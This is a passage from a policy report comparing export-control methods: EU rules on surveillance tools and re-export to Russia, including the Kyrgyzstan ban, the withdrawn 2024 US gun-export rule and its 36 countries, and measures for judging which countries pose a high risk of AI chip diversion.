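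Controls on end users fit chips better because they do not depend on what the product was designed to do. BIS could list a security agency, as it did with the police in Xinjiang, without listing the health ministry. Listing a partner country's agency would be harder diplomatically. The 2024 proposal would have avoided singling out agencies, but it would not have covered the UAE or Saudi Arabia. It was also unclear whether a commercial data center would count as a security end user if it only rented chips to the police and did no monitoring itself.

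Officials would also need to know what happens after the sale. A spyware company may be able to cut off a customer who abuses its product, which is why campaigners wanted the shut-off switches. A chip supplier usually can't do this once it has delivered the hardware, but a data center that rents out chips can close a customer's account. Rights conditions might therefore work better on rented computing power than on chips that a security service owns, as long as the data center is independent of the government renting from it.

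## EU rules on surveillance exports and re-export to Russia

The EU has separate laws for misuse and diversion. Under Article 5 of its Dual-Use Regulation, national officials can require a license for surveillance tools that may be used for repression. They judge each sale individually rather than relying on a list of abusive countries. Under the EU's Russia sanctions, member governments can ban exports of particular goods to a country from which those goods keep reaching Russia. They first used this power in April 2026, against Kyrgyzstan. A lighter rule requires exporters to prohibit resale to Russia in their contracts with buyers.

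### What counts as a surveillance tool

The EU sets common export rules for dual-use goods, but national authorities issue the licenses. Under *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), usually called the Dual-Use Regulation, exporters need a license for anything on a common control list of more than 1,800 entries. The list includes some surveillance equipment, such as devices that intercept mobile phone traffic, and Article 5 extends control to surveillance tools that are not listed. Before 2021, according to Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026), new kinds of surveillance technology could escape regulation until governments added them to an international list.

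Article 5 applies only to items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons", meaning people as opposed to companies. The items must do this by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analyzing data from information and telecommunication systems. The European Commission, which is the EU's executive, and the Council, where national ministers meet, explained this wording in the Council of the EU's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024):

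- Covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of the product's design, though the product may have other uses. Software for billing, marketing or network security generally falls outside the definition.
- Surveillance is covert if people cannot objectively expect it. This can include data from a public place, if someone uses the data for purposes the people there do not know about.
- The data must come from information or telecommunication systems. A street camera on its own is therefore not a surveillance tool in the legal sense, but a system that combines cameras with AI could be.

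If a French company sold a foreign city 5,000 street cameras and software that searches the stored footage for faces, Article 5 would not cover the cameras. It might cover the software, because it analyzes stored data, but only if the developer built it mainly for covert surveillance. If the developer built it to find lost children in airports, the city's police could probably buy it without a license and use it to find protesters.

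General-purpose AI chips fall outside Article 5 for the same reason. Under Article 9 of the regulation, a member state can instead require a license for unlisted goods on human rights grounds. Other member states can then apply the same requirement to particular exports.

### When an exporter needs a license

When a buyer might use the tool for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war, the exporter's duties depend on who has noticed the risk and how sure they are.

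| Situation | What the exporter must do |
|---|---|
| Officials tell the exporter that the tool is, or may be, intended for such a use | Apply for a license |
| The exporter's own checks show that the tool is intended for such a use | Notify officials, who decide whether to require a license |
| The exporter has grounds for suspecting such a use | Apply for a license, but only in member states that have passed a law to this effect |

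Officials can therefore act when misuse is only a possibility, but the EU-wide duty to notify begins only when the exporter is "aware" of the intended misuse. Under the guidelines, being aware means having positive knowledge, and a theoretical risk is not enough. Exporters also have to take steps to find out whether misuse is intended. In a leaflet quoted by Human Rights Watch, Germany's export office warns companies that willfully looking away may amount to awareness.

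Nine member states require a license on suspicion alone: Bulgaria, Croatia, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Romania, Slovenia and Sweden. Belgium does so in part, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026). Human Rights Watch counts France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain among Europe's largest exporters of surveillance tools, but only Italy is one of the nine. A company in Milan that suspected its customer of spying on journalists would have to apply for a license, while a company in Munich with the same suspicion could ship unless it learned more or German officials intervened.

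Member states share information to narrow such gaps. When one of them requires a license under Article 5, it informs the others, which normally have 30 working days to review the case. The Commission publishes the items and, "where appropriate", the destinations only if all 27 agree that a type of sale should need a license. This is the closest Article 5 comes to a country list.

### Warning signs instead of a country list

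The guidelines describe how exporters should screen a sale. They should check whether the product meets the definition, whether someone could misuse it, and who the buyer, any resellers and the final user are. Several findings about the product count as warning signs, or "red flags":

- the seller markets it for covert surveillance
- someone has already misused a similar item for repression
- someone has used it unlawfully against an EU member state or citizen
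- it could become part of a system known for such misuse.

The warning signs are that the user has obvious ties to a government with a record of repression or serious rights violations, belongs to the armed forces or another group that took part in an abusive conflict, or has exported surveillance tools to countries that used them for repression. Exporters should also check the general human rights situation in the destination and the risk that the product will end up with someone else.

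These checks consider the destination country but don't name specific countries. Exporters have to decide for themselves whether a government has a bad record, and the guidelines refer them to findings by the United Nations, the EU and the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU. The EU also uses sanctions to restrict sales of certain surveillance equipment to particular countries. The 2024 guidelines cite measures on Belarus, Iran, Syria, Myanmar and Venezuela, and describe such sanctions as a response to exceptionally grave circumstances.

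Without a country list, officials can question a sale to a friendly government as readily as one to a hostile one. They could consider on its merits an order from the UAE's security services, which the 2024 US proposal on foreign police would not have covered. But a company with 20 employees may have to judge whether a foreign police force commits "serious" violations. *Cybersurveillance and human rights-based catch-all controls* (2022), from the Brussels research institute GRIP, warned that such poorly defined terms could create significant legal uncertainty. The EU guidelines explain some of these terms but still require a judgment in each case, and two exporters could reasonably disagree about the same buyer.

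When deciding whether to grant an export license, officials must "take into account" considerations that include human rights, the intended use and the risk of diversion. Human Rights Watch argues that this is too weak, because officials can consider a government's record and approve the sale anyway.

### Licenses and refusals

EU members approve most sales of surveillance tools. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives the latest figures, for 2024, and totals for 2023.

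| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses granted | 330 | 293 |
| Applications refused | 20 | 13 |
| Refusals as a share of decisions | 5.7% | 4.2% |

Exporters may avoid applying when they expect a refusal, as they do in the United States, so the low refusal rate does not prove that officials are lax. It also does not prove that the sales were safe, because the report does not match decisions to countries.

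The figures cover both listed and unlisted tools, and the report does not count Article 5 cases separately. Companies made 320 applications in 2024, including 233 for telecommunications interception systems, 46 for communication monitoring software and 18 for intrusion software, all of which are on the control list. The other 23 applications cover everything else, including other listed items, so Article 5 can account for only a small part of the total. Either exporters sell few unlisted surveillance tools, or they rarely conclude that a sale falls under Article 5.

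### Sales to Azerbaijan and Rwanda

Human Rights Watch's main complaint is that outsiders cannot check how the rules work. The regulation requires the Commission to report on applications by item, issuing member state and destination, and on the decisions. But under guidelines on data that the Commission issued in January 2024, member states report items and destinations in separate tables, and decisions only as totals. The 2024 report shows that companies applied to sell to 71 destinations, but not which of those destinations would have received intrusion software.

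The Commission told Human Rights Watch that few companies sold such tools when it wrote the guidelines, so more detailed figures might identify them or reveal commercial secrets. The concern has some basis, since a country may have only one known supplier. But the regulation does not require company names, and the Commission's approach also hides which governments receive the tools.

To fill the gap, Human Rights Watch asked authorities in all 27 member states for the data they had sent to Brussels. Seven countries supplied it. Some authorities said they had reported no exports, and 12 requests ended in a refusal or, in one case, no reply. Among the sales that Human Rights Watch could reconstruct were two to governments known for spying on critics:

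- Bulgaria licensed exports of intrusion software, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan in 2022. Security researchers had already documented the Azerbaijani authorities' use of such tools against journalists and civil society.
- Poland licensed exports of interception systems to Rwanda in 2023. Rwandan authorities have used the Pegasus spyware against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017, according to Human Rights Watch.

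Poland's economic development ministry replied that several agencies had assessed the sale and found no risk of human rights violations. Bulgaria's economy ministry claimed "zero tolerance for abuses" but declined to discuss the exports to Azerbaijan, citing commercial secrecy. The data do not identify the products' makers or users, or show that anyone misused these tools.

Both cases involved listed equipment that always needs a license. Article 5 would not have changed the outcome, because officials had already reviewed and approved the sales. A wider definition of surveillance tools helps only if officials are willing to refuse some of the additional applications.

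The Swedish company MSAB makes tools that bypass a phone's passcode and copy its contents, and trade data show exports to India every year from 2023. Swedish officials told Human Rights Watch that such tools may fall outside the EU definition of cyber-surveillance items because they are not specially designed for covert surveillance. Police often use them after seizing a phone, when the owner knows they have it. Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence of misuse in India, but considers the exception a loophole because the tools can extract much of the same information as spyware.

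Human Rights Watch wants the EU to require exporters to publish their risk assessments and governments to report the exporter, user, destination, value and outcome for each application. The European Commission has begun a general evaluation of the regulation and planned a public consultation for July 2026, according to its *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). The regulation also requires a separate evaluation of Article 5.

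### The ban on exports to Kyrgyzstan

EU sanctions bar European companies from selling machine tools, electronics and many other goods to Russia. Russian buyers can still get these goods through companies in countries that trade freely with both sides. The EU at first responded by pressing those countries' governments and restricting individual companies. In June 2023 the Commission presented a power to ban exports of particular sanctioned goods to a whole country, calling this a "last resort measure", according to *EU targets Kyrgyzstan as Brussels seeks to prevent Russian sanctions evasion*, published by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank.

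Article 12f of the EU's main Russia sanctions regulation allows the EU to ban exports of certain goods to a non-EU country. The goods must already be barred from export to Russia and carry a high and continuing risk of being resold there. The EU must first try to get the country to stop the trade, and all 27 member governments must then agree to the ban.

EU governments adopted the ban on certain exports to Kyrgyzstan on April 23, 2026, in their 20th package of Russia sanctions, and it took effect the next day. It covers metalworking machining centers and data transmission equipment, including network switches and routers, according to Baker McKenzie's *EU implements 20th sanctions package against Russia*. Investigators have identified such goods in Russian drone and missile production, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU's 20th Russia Sanctions Package*.

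The evidence was mostly statistical. EU exports of these goods to Kyrgyzstan in the first ten months of 2025 were nearly 800% higher than before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, according to a draft described in RFE/RL's *Kyrgyzstan May Be First State Targeted Under EU Anti‑Circumvention Rules*. Kyrgyz exports of the same goods to Russia had risen by about 1,200%. The EU concluded that Kyrgyz authorities had not introduced effective controls despite repeated talks. Its sanctions envoy, David O'Sullivan, had raised the matter in Bishkek, the Kyrgyz capital, in February.

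An 800% rise means nine times the original amount, which might still be small in a country that bought little before the war. The increase in imports alone could reflect economic growth or new factories. The matching rise in exports to Russia is much harder to explain innocently, though some of those goods may have come from outside the EU. Together, the two figures are better evidence than any BIS has published for Brazil or Indonesia.

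Investigative reporting also supports the EU's case. The Insider's *EU bans sale of CNC machines to Kyrgyzstan* describes a Kyrgyz company and its Russian partner that the United States had sanctioned for obtaining Czech machine tools. The outlet found that their founders had competed on the same fishing team. It also reported that a Latvian company exported $1.3 million of Western-made industrial equipment to Russia in 2024 through Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan.

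The EU could impose the ban without proving that the Kyrgyz government had intended the re-exports to Russia. But the ban also applies to a telephone company in Bishkek that needs European routers, even if it can prove that it will keep them. This is a good reason to try other measures first. Kyrgyzstan's first deputy cabinet chair, Daniyar Amangeldiev, warned that the ban would have "consequences for our image".

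The power is also hard to use because it requires unanimity. RFE/RL's diplomatic sources thought Germany might oppose the ban to protect its exports of machinery and electronics. Governments had expected to adopt the package by the end of February and took about two months longer, although other disputes may have caused the delay.

A ban on one country leaves routes through its neighbors open. In July 2026 the EU listed two companies from Kazakhstan, three from Kyrgyzstan and a Kyrgyz bank, according to Ismailov's *EU Sanctions Kazakhstan Kyrgyzstan Firms in Latest Russia Package* (2026). It did not extend the country-wide ban to Kazakhstan. In November the Commission proposed barring EU companies from dealing with any crypto business registered in Kyrgyzstan, according to BlackSeaNews' *ЄС готує «удар» по схемі обходу Росією санкцій через Киргизстан*. The EU regards the Kyrgyz crypto sector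 as another channel for evading sanctions.

The trade figures behind the ban end in October 2025, so they cannot show whether it has worked. The European Court of Auditors' *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026) found that sanctions had largely stopped direct exports of the goods Russia's military needs most, but that circumvention remained a problem. It also warned of "forum-shopping", in which companies exploit differences in how member states enforce the same sanctions. A machine bound for Kyrgyzstan could therefore get past the ban by leaving the EU through a country with weaker checks.

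### "No re-export to Russia" clauses

Since March 2024, Article 12g of the same sanctions regulation has required exporters of certain sensitive goods to include a "no re-export to Russia" clause in their contracts. The buyer promises not to send the goods to Russia or resell them for use there. The rule covers aviation goods, firearms and "common high-priority items", which Russia needs for its weapons. Sales to buyers in partner countries such as the United States and Japan are exempt.

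The contract must also give the exporter an adequate remedy for a breach, such as a penalty or the right to cancel later deliveries. If the exporter learns of a breach, it must tell its national authorities.

The EU's 20th package applies a similar condition to oil tankers, which Russia needs to export its oil. Companies that sell tankers to other countries already had to notify the authorities. They must now also investigate the buyer and include contract terms against diversion to Russia, according to Mondaq's *EU adopts 20th package against Russia*.

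A clause banning re-export to Russia places almost no burden on an honest buyer, which never planned to resell the goods there. It also gives the exporter a reason to ask questions and a contractual claim if the goods turn up in Russia. But it binds only the company that signs it. A trading company with no assets can sign, resell the goods and close, leaving the exporter unable to recover damages.

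The Kyrgyz figures suggest that a promise not to re-export may do little to stop determined smugglers. The EU described the goods flowing through Kyrgyzstan as common high-priority items, so exporters should have been using the clause for them since 2024. Exports were still about nine times their prewar level in 2025. They might have been higher without the clause, but it clearly did not close the route. Gigabyte's agreement with its Malaysian customer also failed to keep a rack of Nvidia chips out of Shanghai.

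### Judging the use, naming the country, binding the buyer

The three approaches place the work of assessing risk on different people and have different costs for honest buyers.

| | Article 5 | Ban on a country | Contract clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | The exporter and a national licensing office | All 27 EU governments | The exporter, when choosing its customer |
| Main evidence | The tool's design and the buyer's likely use of it | Trade figures and the country's response to EU pressure | The buyer's promise |
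| Effect on an honest buyer | Possible delay while officials review the sale | Loss of the banned goods from EU suppliers | One more term in the contract |
| Easiest way around it | Hide the real user or the intended use | Route the goods through a neighboring country | Sign and resell anyway |

Judging exports by their intended use suits surveillance tools because the same product can help one police force catch kidnappers and another track dissidents. Trade statistics would not show that difference, but they do show a sudden flow of machine tools through a small country, and officials can act on that pattern without finding out what each buyer intends. The weakness of Article 5 is that it relies mostly on evidence about future use, collected by an exporter who wants to make the sale.

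Unlike the other two, a country ban does not require the buyer's cooperation, but it is the hardest to limit to the people responsible. The EU reduced that problem by banning two categories of goods instead of all trade.

Governments can require the no-re-export clause for dozens of countries because doing so doesn't accuse any of them of wrongdoing. They can also combine it with a ban, as the EU has in effect done by requiring clauses widely and using the ban only for Kyrgyzstan. Neither measure would prevent misuse, since a Rwandan agency could keep a promise not to resell its Polish equipment and still use it to monitor the president's opponents.

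## The 2024 US gun-export rule and its 36 countries

Under a US rule that took effect on May 30, 2024, BIS presumed it would refuse licenses to export most guns to private buyers in 36 countries. The State Department had considered diversion and misuse together and found a "substantial risk" that guns sold to such buyers there would be diverted or misused. BIS withdrew the rule on September 30, 2025.

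BIS had taken over licensing of most non-automatic and semi-automatic guns from the State Department in March 2020. Exporters no longer had to register and pay fees, and one license could cover several buyers. Exports of these guns to the 36 countries rose by 60%, from $63 million in fiscal years 2017–2019 to $101 million in 2021–2023, while exports to all other countries rose by 4%. Exports to Pakistan, Guatemala and Panama rose the most, and exports to nine of the 36 countries fell. The figures come from *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. They do not prove that the transfer caused the increase.

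### Guns at foreign crime scenes

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped issuing new gun-export licenses for private buyers in most countries while it reviewed its policy. Much of its evidence came from gun traces, in which the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) looks up the sales history of a recovered gun at the request of foreign police. BIS's *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2024) reports that at least 18,749 guns, or 11% of those ATF traced for foreign police between 2017 and 2021, had left the United States lawfully. The share was at least 19% in Central America and 37% outside North America.

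These percentages show where crime guns came from, not how often exported guns end up in crimes. If a country lawfully imported 100,000 guns and its police traced 1,000 crime guns, 400 of them from those imports, lawful exports would make up 40% of the traced guns, but police would have traced only 0.4% of the exports. Police also trace only some of the guns they find. The traces do show that some guns sold under license reached criminals, which is harder to dismiss than a general worry about crime in the region.

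BIS also cited individual cases, including one in which a gun licensed for export to one country was taken across a border and used in a political assassination. *This is Not the Time to Relax the Rules on U.S. Firearms* (Klasing and Waltz, 2026), an article for Amnesty International USA, reports that the gun had gone to Peru and the victim was a presidential candidate in Ecuador. In another case, resellers in third countries passed guns and ammunition to Russia. The original buyers in BIS's cases were all private.

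### Seven risk factors

BIS asked the State Department which countries were most dangerous. The answer came in April 2024 from Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary for arms control. Jenkins (2024), in *Foreign Policy Guidance on Firearms Export Policy*, listed seven factors:

- Firearms trafficking, including past diversion or misuse of lawful exports.
- Terrorism, because terrorist groups seek diverted guns and their attacks leave police with fewer resources for other crime.
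- Corruption, because officials may drain police budgets or work with traffickers.
- Human rights abuses and political violence. A government that uses its police against opponents may be unable or unwilling to stop traffickers, and militias often traffic guns themselves.
- State fragility, because weak governments struggle to control the legal gun trade and may slide into conflict.
- Organized crime and gangs, which sell diverted guns as well as using them.
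- Drug trafficking, because traffickers arm themselves to protect their business and resist the police.

Officials gathered evidence on each factor from sources such as the Corruption Perceptions Index, the Global Terrorism Index, human rights reports and, where feasible, ATF traces. They then consulted US embassies, which could correct misleading evidence. Embassy staff in one country pointed out that guns there often came from a neighboring country rather than from diverted lawful exports. Jenkins did not name the country, but the description fits Mexico, which was not on the list despite its drug cartels.

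The memorandum gave no weights, scores or cut-off points. Several factors overlap, so a country with powerful drug gangs could do badly on trafficking, organized crime, drugs and corruption for much the same reason. Embassy staff also considered trade and "diplomatic sensitivities", and outsiders cannot tell whether these kept any country off the list.

The 36 countries were:

- in Latin America and the Caribbean, the Bahamas, Belize, Bolivia, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Guyana, Honduras, Jamaica, Panama, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname, and Trinidad and Tobago
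- in Africa, Burkina Faso, Burundi, Chad, Mali, Mozambique, Niger, Nigeria and Uganda
- in Asia and the Pacific, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Nepal, Pakistan, Papua New Guinea, Tajikistan, Vietnam and Yemen.

The list left out Haiti, Venezuela and other countries under US arms embargoes because the same rule set a stricter policy of denial for gun exports to them.

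Combining the risks of diversion and misuse makes more sense for guns than for chips, because gangs and weak policing make a pistol more likely both to be stolen and to be used to shoot someone. But the human rights factor mostly served as another sign of diversion risk. Klasing and Waltz write that the countries were listed because of their governments' poor human rights records, which overstates the role of one of seven factors.

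### Who could still buy

The strictest terms applied only to private buyers, including gun shops, distributors and individuals.

| Buyer | New applications | Existing licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Private buyer in one of the 36 countries | Presumption of denial | Revoked on July 1, 2024 |
| Government buyer in one of the 36 countries | Case-by-case review | Unchanged |
| Private buyer in most other countries | Case-by-case review, with a presumption of denial if BIS found a substantial risk | Ended by May 30, 2025 |
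| Private buyer in Israel, Ukraine or Country Group A:1 | As in the row above | Unchanged |

New licenses generally lasted one year instead of four, so that officials could respond sooner to a coup or a rise in violence. An exporter could overcome the presumption of denial by showing that a particular sale posed no substantial risk. BIS gave the example of a sale to a private security company guarding a foreign embassy.

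For countries outside Group A:1, exporters also had to submit purchase orders and, if the buyer was an individual, passport or identity card details. Exporters had previously shipped less than 20% of the quantities on their licenses, so BIS could not use license figures to judge real demand.

BIS treated governments more leniently because they usually guard and count their guns better than private owners do. That is a good reason to expect less diversion, but it does not address misuse, since police can shoot protesters with guns that are properly guarded and counted. Officials considered human rights when reviewing sales to governments, but they did not start with a presumption against approval, so sales to a gun shop in Uganda faced a stricter test than sales to the Ugandan police.

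### Effects on sales

The Commerce Department expected the restrictions on the 36 countries to cost exporters about $40 million a year, or 7% of average annual gun exports of $600 million, according to the news report *US to announce new restrictions on firearm exports, official says*. Sales to these countries "slowed to a trickle" between July 2024 and September 2025, according to Klasing and Waltz. Exports of handguns and semi-automatic rifles to Guatemala, which was Latin America's largest importer of US guns in 2023, fell to nearly zero.

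The case for restrictions was also strongest in Guatemala. Klasing and Waltz report that two-thirds of the US-sourced guns recovered at crime scenes there in 2024 had been exported lawfully. However, lower sales do not prove that violence fell. Guns last for decades, so criminals could keep using those already in the country, and dealers could buy new ones from other suppliers.

Gun makers expected to lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year, much more than the department estimated. Lost sales to the 36 countries could not account for most of that, because those countries had been buying only about $34 million worth of guns a year, not counting ammunition and parts, according to GAO. Most of a loss that large would have had to come from terms that applied more widely, such as shorter licenses, extra paperwork and new license requirements for rifle scopes and some shotguns going to allies.

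### The dispute in Congress

Opposition began with the licensing pause, when 46 Republican senators questioned its justification, according to Reuters' *Republican senators raise ‘significant concerns’ on US firearms export pause*. After BIS issued the rule, the gun industry trade association NSSF (2024) accused the Biden administration of using national security as a pretext to hamper the industry. Senators also argued that BIS had not properly weighed the economic harm and that China would gain the lost sales, according to Senator Hyde-Smith's office's *Hyde-Smith, Colleagues Seek to Stop Commerce Rule Curtailing U.S. Firearms Exports*.

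Republicans in both houses of the U.S. Congress introduced resolutions to overturn the rule, but neither became law. The Senate sponsors included JD Vance and Marco Rubio, who became vice president and secretary of state in 2025.

Thirty-five civil society groups urged Congress to keep the rule, arguing that it would reduce diversion, political violence and human rights abuses. Their letter, the Center for American Progress' *Firearm Export Congressional Letter* (2024), conceded that parts of the rule could be improved. Some supporters wanted BIS to add countries or presume denial for private buyers worldwide.

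The objection about foreign competitors has merit, because many countries make pistols and rifles that contain no US technology. If the United States refuses an export, a criminal may just use another brand of gun. The refusal still keeps American companies from supplying the gun, which matters if the aim is partly to distance the United States from abuses.

### Why BIS withdrew the rule

In March 2025, 88 Republican members of Congress asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick to rescind the rule, according to AmmoLand's *GOP Lawmakers Urge Commerce Secretary to Reverse Biden’s Gun Export Ban* (2025). BIS announced the rule's withdrawal on September 29, effective the next day.

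In *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the list of 36 countries, restored four-year licenses and abolished a working group, chaired by the State Department, that had reviewed gun applications. It argued that the burden on exporters was too great for the security benefit, and that guns should not face stricter licensing than the more sensitive military items it also controls. BIS kept the new product codes that separate semi-automatic guns from others, because they help investigators look for diversion. Most pistols and rifles still need a license for every country, so officials can still refuse a sale.

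In its replies to public comments, BIS did not dispute the trace data. It wrote that it had no figures on how much the presumption of denial would harm businesses, and that its ordinary review was enough to protect national security. Seven months earlier, GAO had found serious weaknesses in that review. The State Department divided its part of the review between two bureaus and had no department-wide guidance. BIS had no dedicated staff to check buyers in regions at high risk of gun diversion, and sometimes relied on Commerce employees whose main job was to promote exports. The same employee might introduce an American company to a foreign distributor and later have to inspect that distributor.

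Gun politics also played a part in the withdrawal. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden-Era Firearms Rule* (2025), bureau head Jeffrey Kessler rejected a "war on the Second Amendment", which protects Americans' right to bear arms. But the withdrawal rule states that the 2024 restrictions had "no effect on the rights" of gun owners in the United States.

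Klasing and Waltz thought the reversal might be unlawful as "arbitrary or capricious", because BIS had dismissed its own earlier security arguments without addressing them. Several senators led by Elizabeth Warren wrote to the department in protest, and more than 80 non-governmental organizations signed a statement against the change.

### Why the gun and chip lists differ

Indonesia and Malaysia were on the gun list, and both are among the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 over the risk of chip diversion. The other three, Brazil, Singapore and Thailand, were not on the gun list.

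Trade volume does not explain the difference. Brazil reported importing $527 million worth of small arms between 2019 and 2024, more than any other Latin American country, according to Small Arms Survey's *The small arms trade in Latin America*. The top five importers of US semi-automatic pistols in 2023 were Thailand, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Guatemala and the Philippines, according to the Center for American Progress. Of these, only Guatemala was on the gun list.

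Risk depends on who wants the product and what they need to use it. Gangs want pistols where they operate, and a single pistol is enough to kill someone, so the risk from guns depends heavily on local crime and policing. Chip smugglers sell mainly to China, so they look for places with a large legal trade in servers. Singapore suits them well, although it has strict gun laws and little violent crime. Armed groups in Chad want guns, but the country has few AI servers to divert.

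The seven gun factors would be a poor guide to chip smuggling. Drug trafficking would count heavily against Colombia, although drug gangs have little use for AI chips such as the H100. Corruption is more relevant, because a bribed customs officer can let through chips as well as guns.

The overlap on Indonesia and Malaysia may be a coincidence, since the memorandum gave no reasons for listing individual countries. US gun exports to both were already falling, from $13.4 million to $7.4 million for Indonesia and from $1.9 million to $1.4 million for Malaysia between the two periods GAO compared.

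### Criteria, assessor and default

Officials were more open about how they had chosen the countries for the gun rule than for the November 2026 chip rule. Buyers also knew how the gun rule applied to them.

| | Gun rule, 2024 | Chip rule for five countries, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who assessed the countries | The State Department, in a signed memorandum | No named assessor |
| Criteria for choosing them | Seven factors, with data sources | None published, only a general concern about diversion |
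| Starting point for applications | Presumption of denial for private buyers | Case-by-case review |
| Plan for updating the list | Yearly review led by the State Department | No fixed schedule |

Some earlier chip rules also stated a default, such as the 2023 rule's presumption of approval for ordinary buyers in Vietnam. A default helps a company decide whether to apply. A Thai data center seeking chips today has no default to go by, but case-by-case review gives it a better chance of approval than a Guatemalan gun shop had in 2024.

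The published method did not lead to regular changes. In May 2025, a year after the rule took effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 742* (2024) still listed the original 36 countries.

The method also gave governments little guidance on how to get off the list. Jenkins wrote that a listing did not necessarily reflect a government's efforts or its cooperation with the United States. A government could tighten its gun laws and still remain on the list because of gangs or a neighboring war. The chip rule gives governments a clearer incentive, because better controls and cooperation count in their favor.

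## Which tests identify a high-risk country

Governments have used four kinds of evidence to judge whether a country is high-risk. Records are evidence of past diversion, such as prosecutions, seizures and failed site inspections. Capacity is a government's ability to prevent diversion through export laws, enforcement and cooperation with other countries. Exposure is the opportunity for diversion, for instance through a large chip trade or many foreign-owned data centers. Conduct is how the government behaves, especially whether it spies on or imprisons its critics.

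Officials have rarely used all four tests. The 2007 Group C proposal left out conduct. The State Department included it for the gun rule, alongside records of trafficking. The EU relied on trade figures and Kyrgyzstan's failure to act on them. BIS published no test for the five countries in its November 2026 rule, and it described the risk of diversion as "higher-than-normal" in the summary but "unacceptable" in the background section. Some countries will always be riskier than normal, however little smuggling there is, but whether a risk is unacceptable depends on how much diversion Washington will tolerate.

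### Records

Public evidence of chip diversion comes mostly from court cases, customs seizures, journalism, and additions to BIS's Entity List and Unverified List. An analyst could build a country measure from these sources by assigning each case to the places the goods passed through.

Such a measure would depend on very few cases, since Super Micro and Megaspeed account for most of the chips in Epoch AI's list of allegations. Thailand would rank at or near the top if Bloomberg correctly identified the Super Micro buyer as a Bangkok firm, and far lower if not.

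Records are still the most direct evidence of diversion, because they concern particular goods that moved, or allegedly moved, to the wrong place. But they arrive late. BIS did not list Megaspeed, which was founded in 2023, until November 2026.

### Capacity

The most detailed public measure of capacity is the Peddling Peril Index, from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington non-profit that works mainly on nuclear weapons. *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024) ranks 200 countries and territories on 104 indicators worth up to 1,300 points. The indicators fall into five areas, and enforcement and financing carry the most weight.

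| Area | Average share of available points earned |
|---|---|
| Legislation | 63% |
| International commitments | 58% |
| Ability to monitor and detect strategic trade | 54% |
| Enforcement | 42% |
| Preventing the financing of weapons programs | 30% |

Scores ranged from -188 to 1,083. The average was 579, up from 546 in 2021, and only 79 countries earned more than half the points. Albright and colleagues divided countries into three tiers: those that can supply strategic goods, those that smugglers might use for transshipment, and the rest. This lets officials compare one trading hub with another, rather than with a landlocked country that has few factories.

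The index has limits as a test for chip smuggling. Its indicators center on nuclear and other weapons, and the researchers collected the data in 2022 and 2023. Richer countries scored higher, partly because they can afford licensing offices and trained customs officers. Smugglers may also target countries with good scores. Albright and colleagues wrote that Russia's search for military parts had made even countries with well-developed controls vulnerable.

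Malaysia shows how quickly such data can go out of date. In July 2025, its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (2025) announced that all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance US-origin AI chips would need a permit, with immediate effect. The ministry used an existing power over goods that are not on its control list. Traders must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if they know, or have reason to suspect, that someone will misuse the goods. This strengthened the law at once, but the ministry could not train inspectors as quickly.

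According to Eco-Business's *The US-China AI chip war*, Malaysia acted faster than its neighbors, Thailand was more exposed, and Singapore started from a much stronger position.

### Exposure

Customs statistics are the main public measure of exposure. They show how many servers or graphics processors a country imports, but rarely which models. Analysts can also consider the capacity of the country's data centers and the share that foreign companies own or rent.

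These figures measure only the opportunity for smuggling, since a country can import many chips and keep all of them. A mismatch between two countries' records of the same trade is more telling. Chinese and Malaysian figures for servers, for example, differ by more than $3 billion, a gap that needs an explanation.

Foreign ownership is a poor test for smuggling, because a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia never receives the hardware. BIS now controls large rentals separately.

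### Conduct

Freedom House, a Washington-based non-profit, publishes two widely used measures of countries' conduct. *Freedom in the World* gives each country up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. According to Global Democracy Coalition's *Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026), outside analysts assess 195 countries and 13 territories, expert advisers check their conclusions, and both groups agree on the result with Freedom House staff. The 2026 edition covers events in 2025.

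*Freedom on the Net* scores internet freedom on 21 questions, also out of 100. Freedom House rates countries with 70 or more points Free, those with 40 to 69 Partly Free, and the rest Not Free.

Neither measure scores government use of AI for surveillance separately. The closest item is a *Freedom on the Net* question on whether state surveillance of internet activity infringes users' privacy. Freedom House gives Singapore 2 points out of 6 on it. The question covers the internet, so a country could install facial recognition cameras on every street with little effect on its score.

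That question belongs to a 40-point group on violations of users' rights, which also covers data collection by companies, hacking, and violence by private groups as well as by the state. This breadth may help explain why Brazil, a democracy, gets 19 points in this group and Malaysia gets 20. An official trying to predict what a police force would do with AI chips would need the answers to individual questions, not just the total.

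Other weaknesses would matter if governments used these scores to set export terms:

- Cut-offs turn small differences into large ones. Georgia scored exactly 70 on internet freedom in 2025, the lowest score that counts as Free, and fell to Partly Free a year later.
- Labels can differ even when scores match. Albania and Bolivia both score 69 in *Freedom in the World*, but Albania is Partly Free and Bolivia is Free, because the labels give different weight to political rights and civil liberties.
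- Coverage depends on money. Vesteinsson (2026), in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, reported that Freedom House had paused coverage of 34 of the 72 countries in *Freedom on the Net*. An export rule tied to the index would suddenly have no current score for almost half of them.
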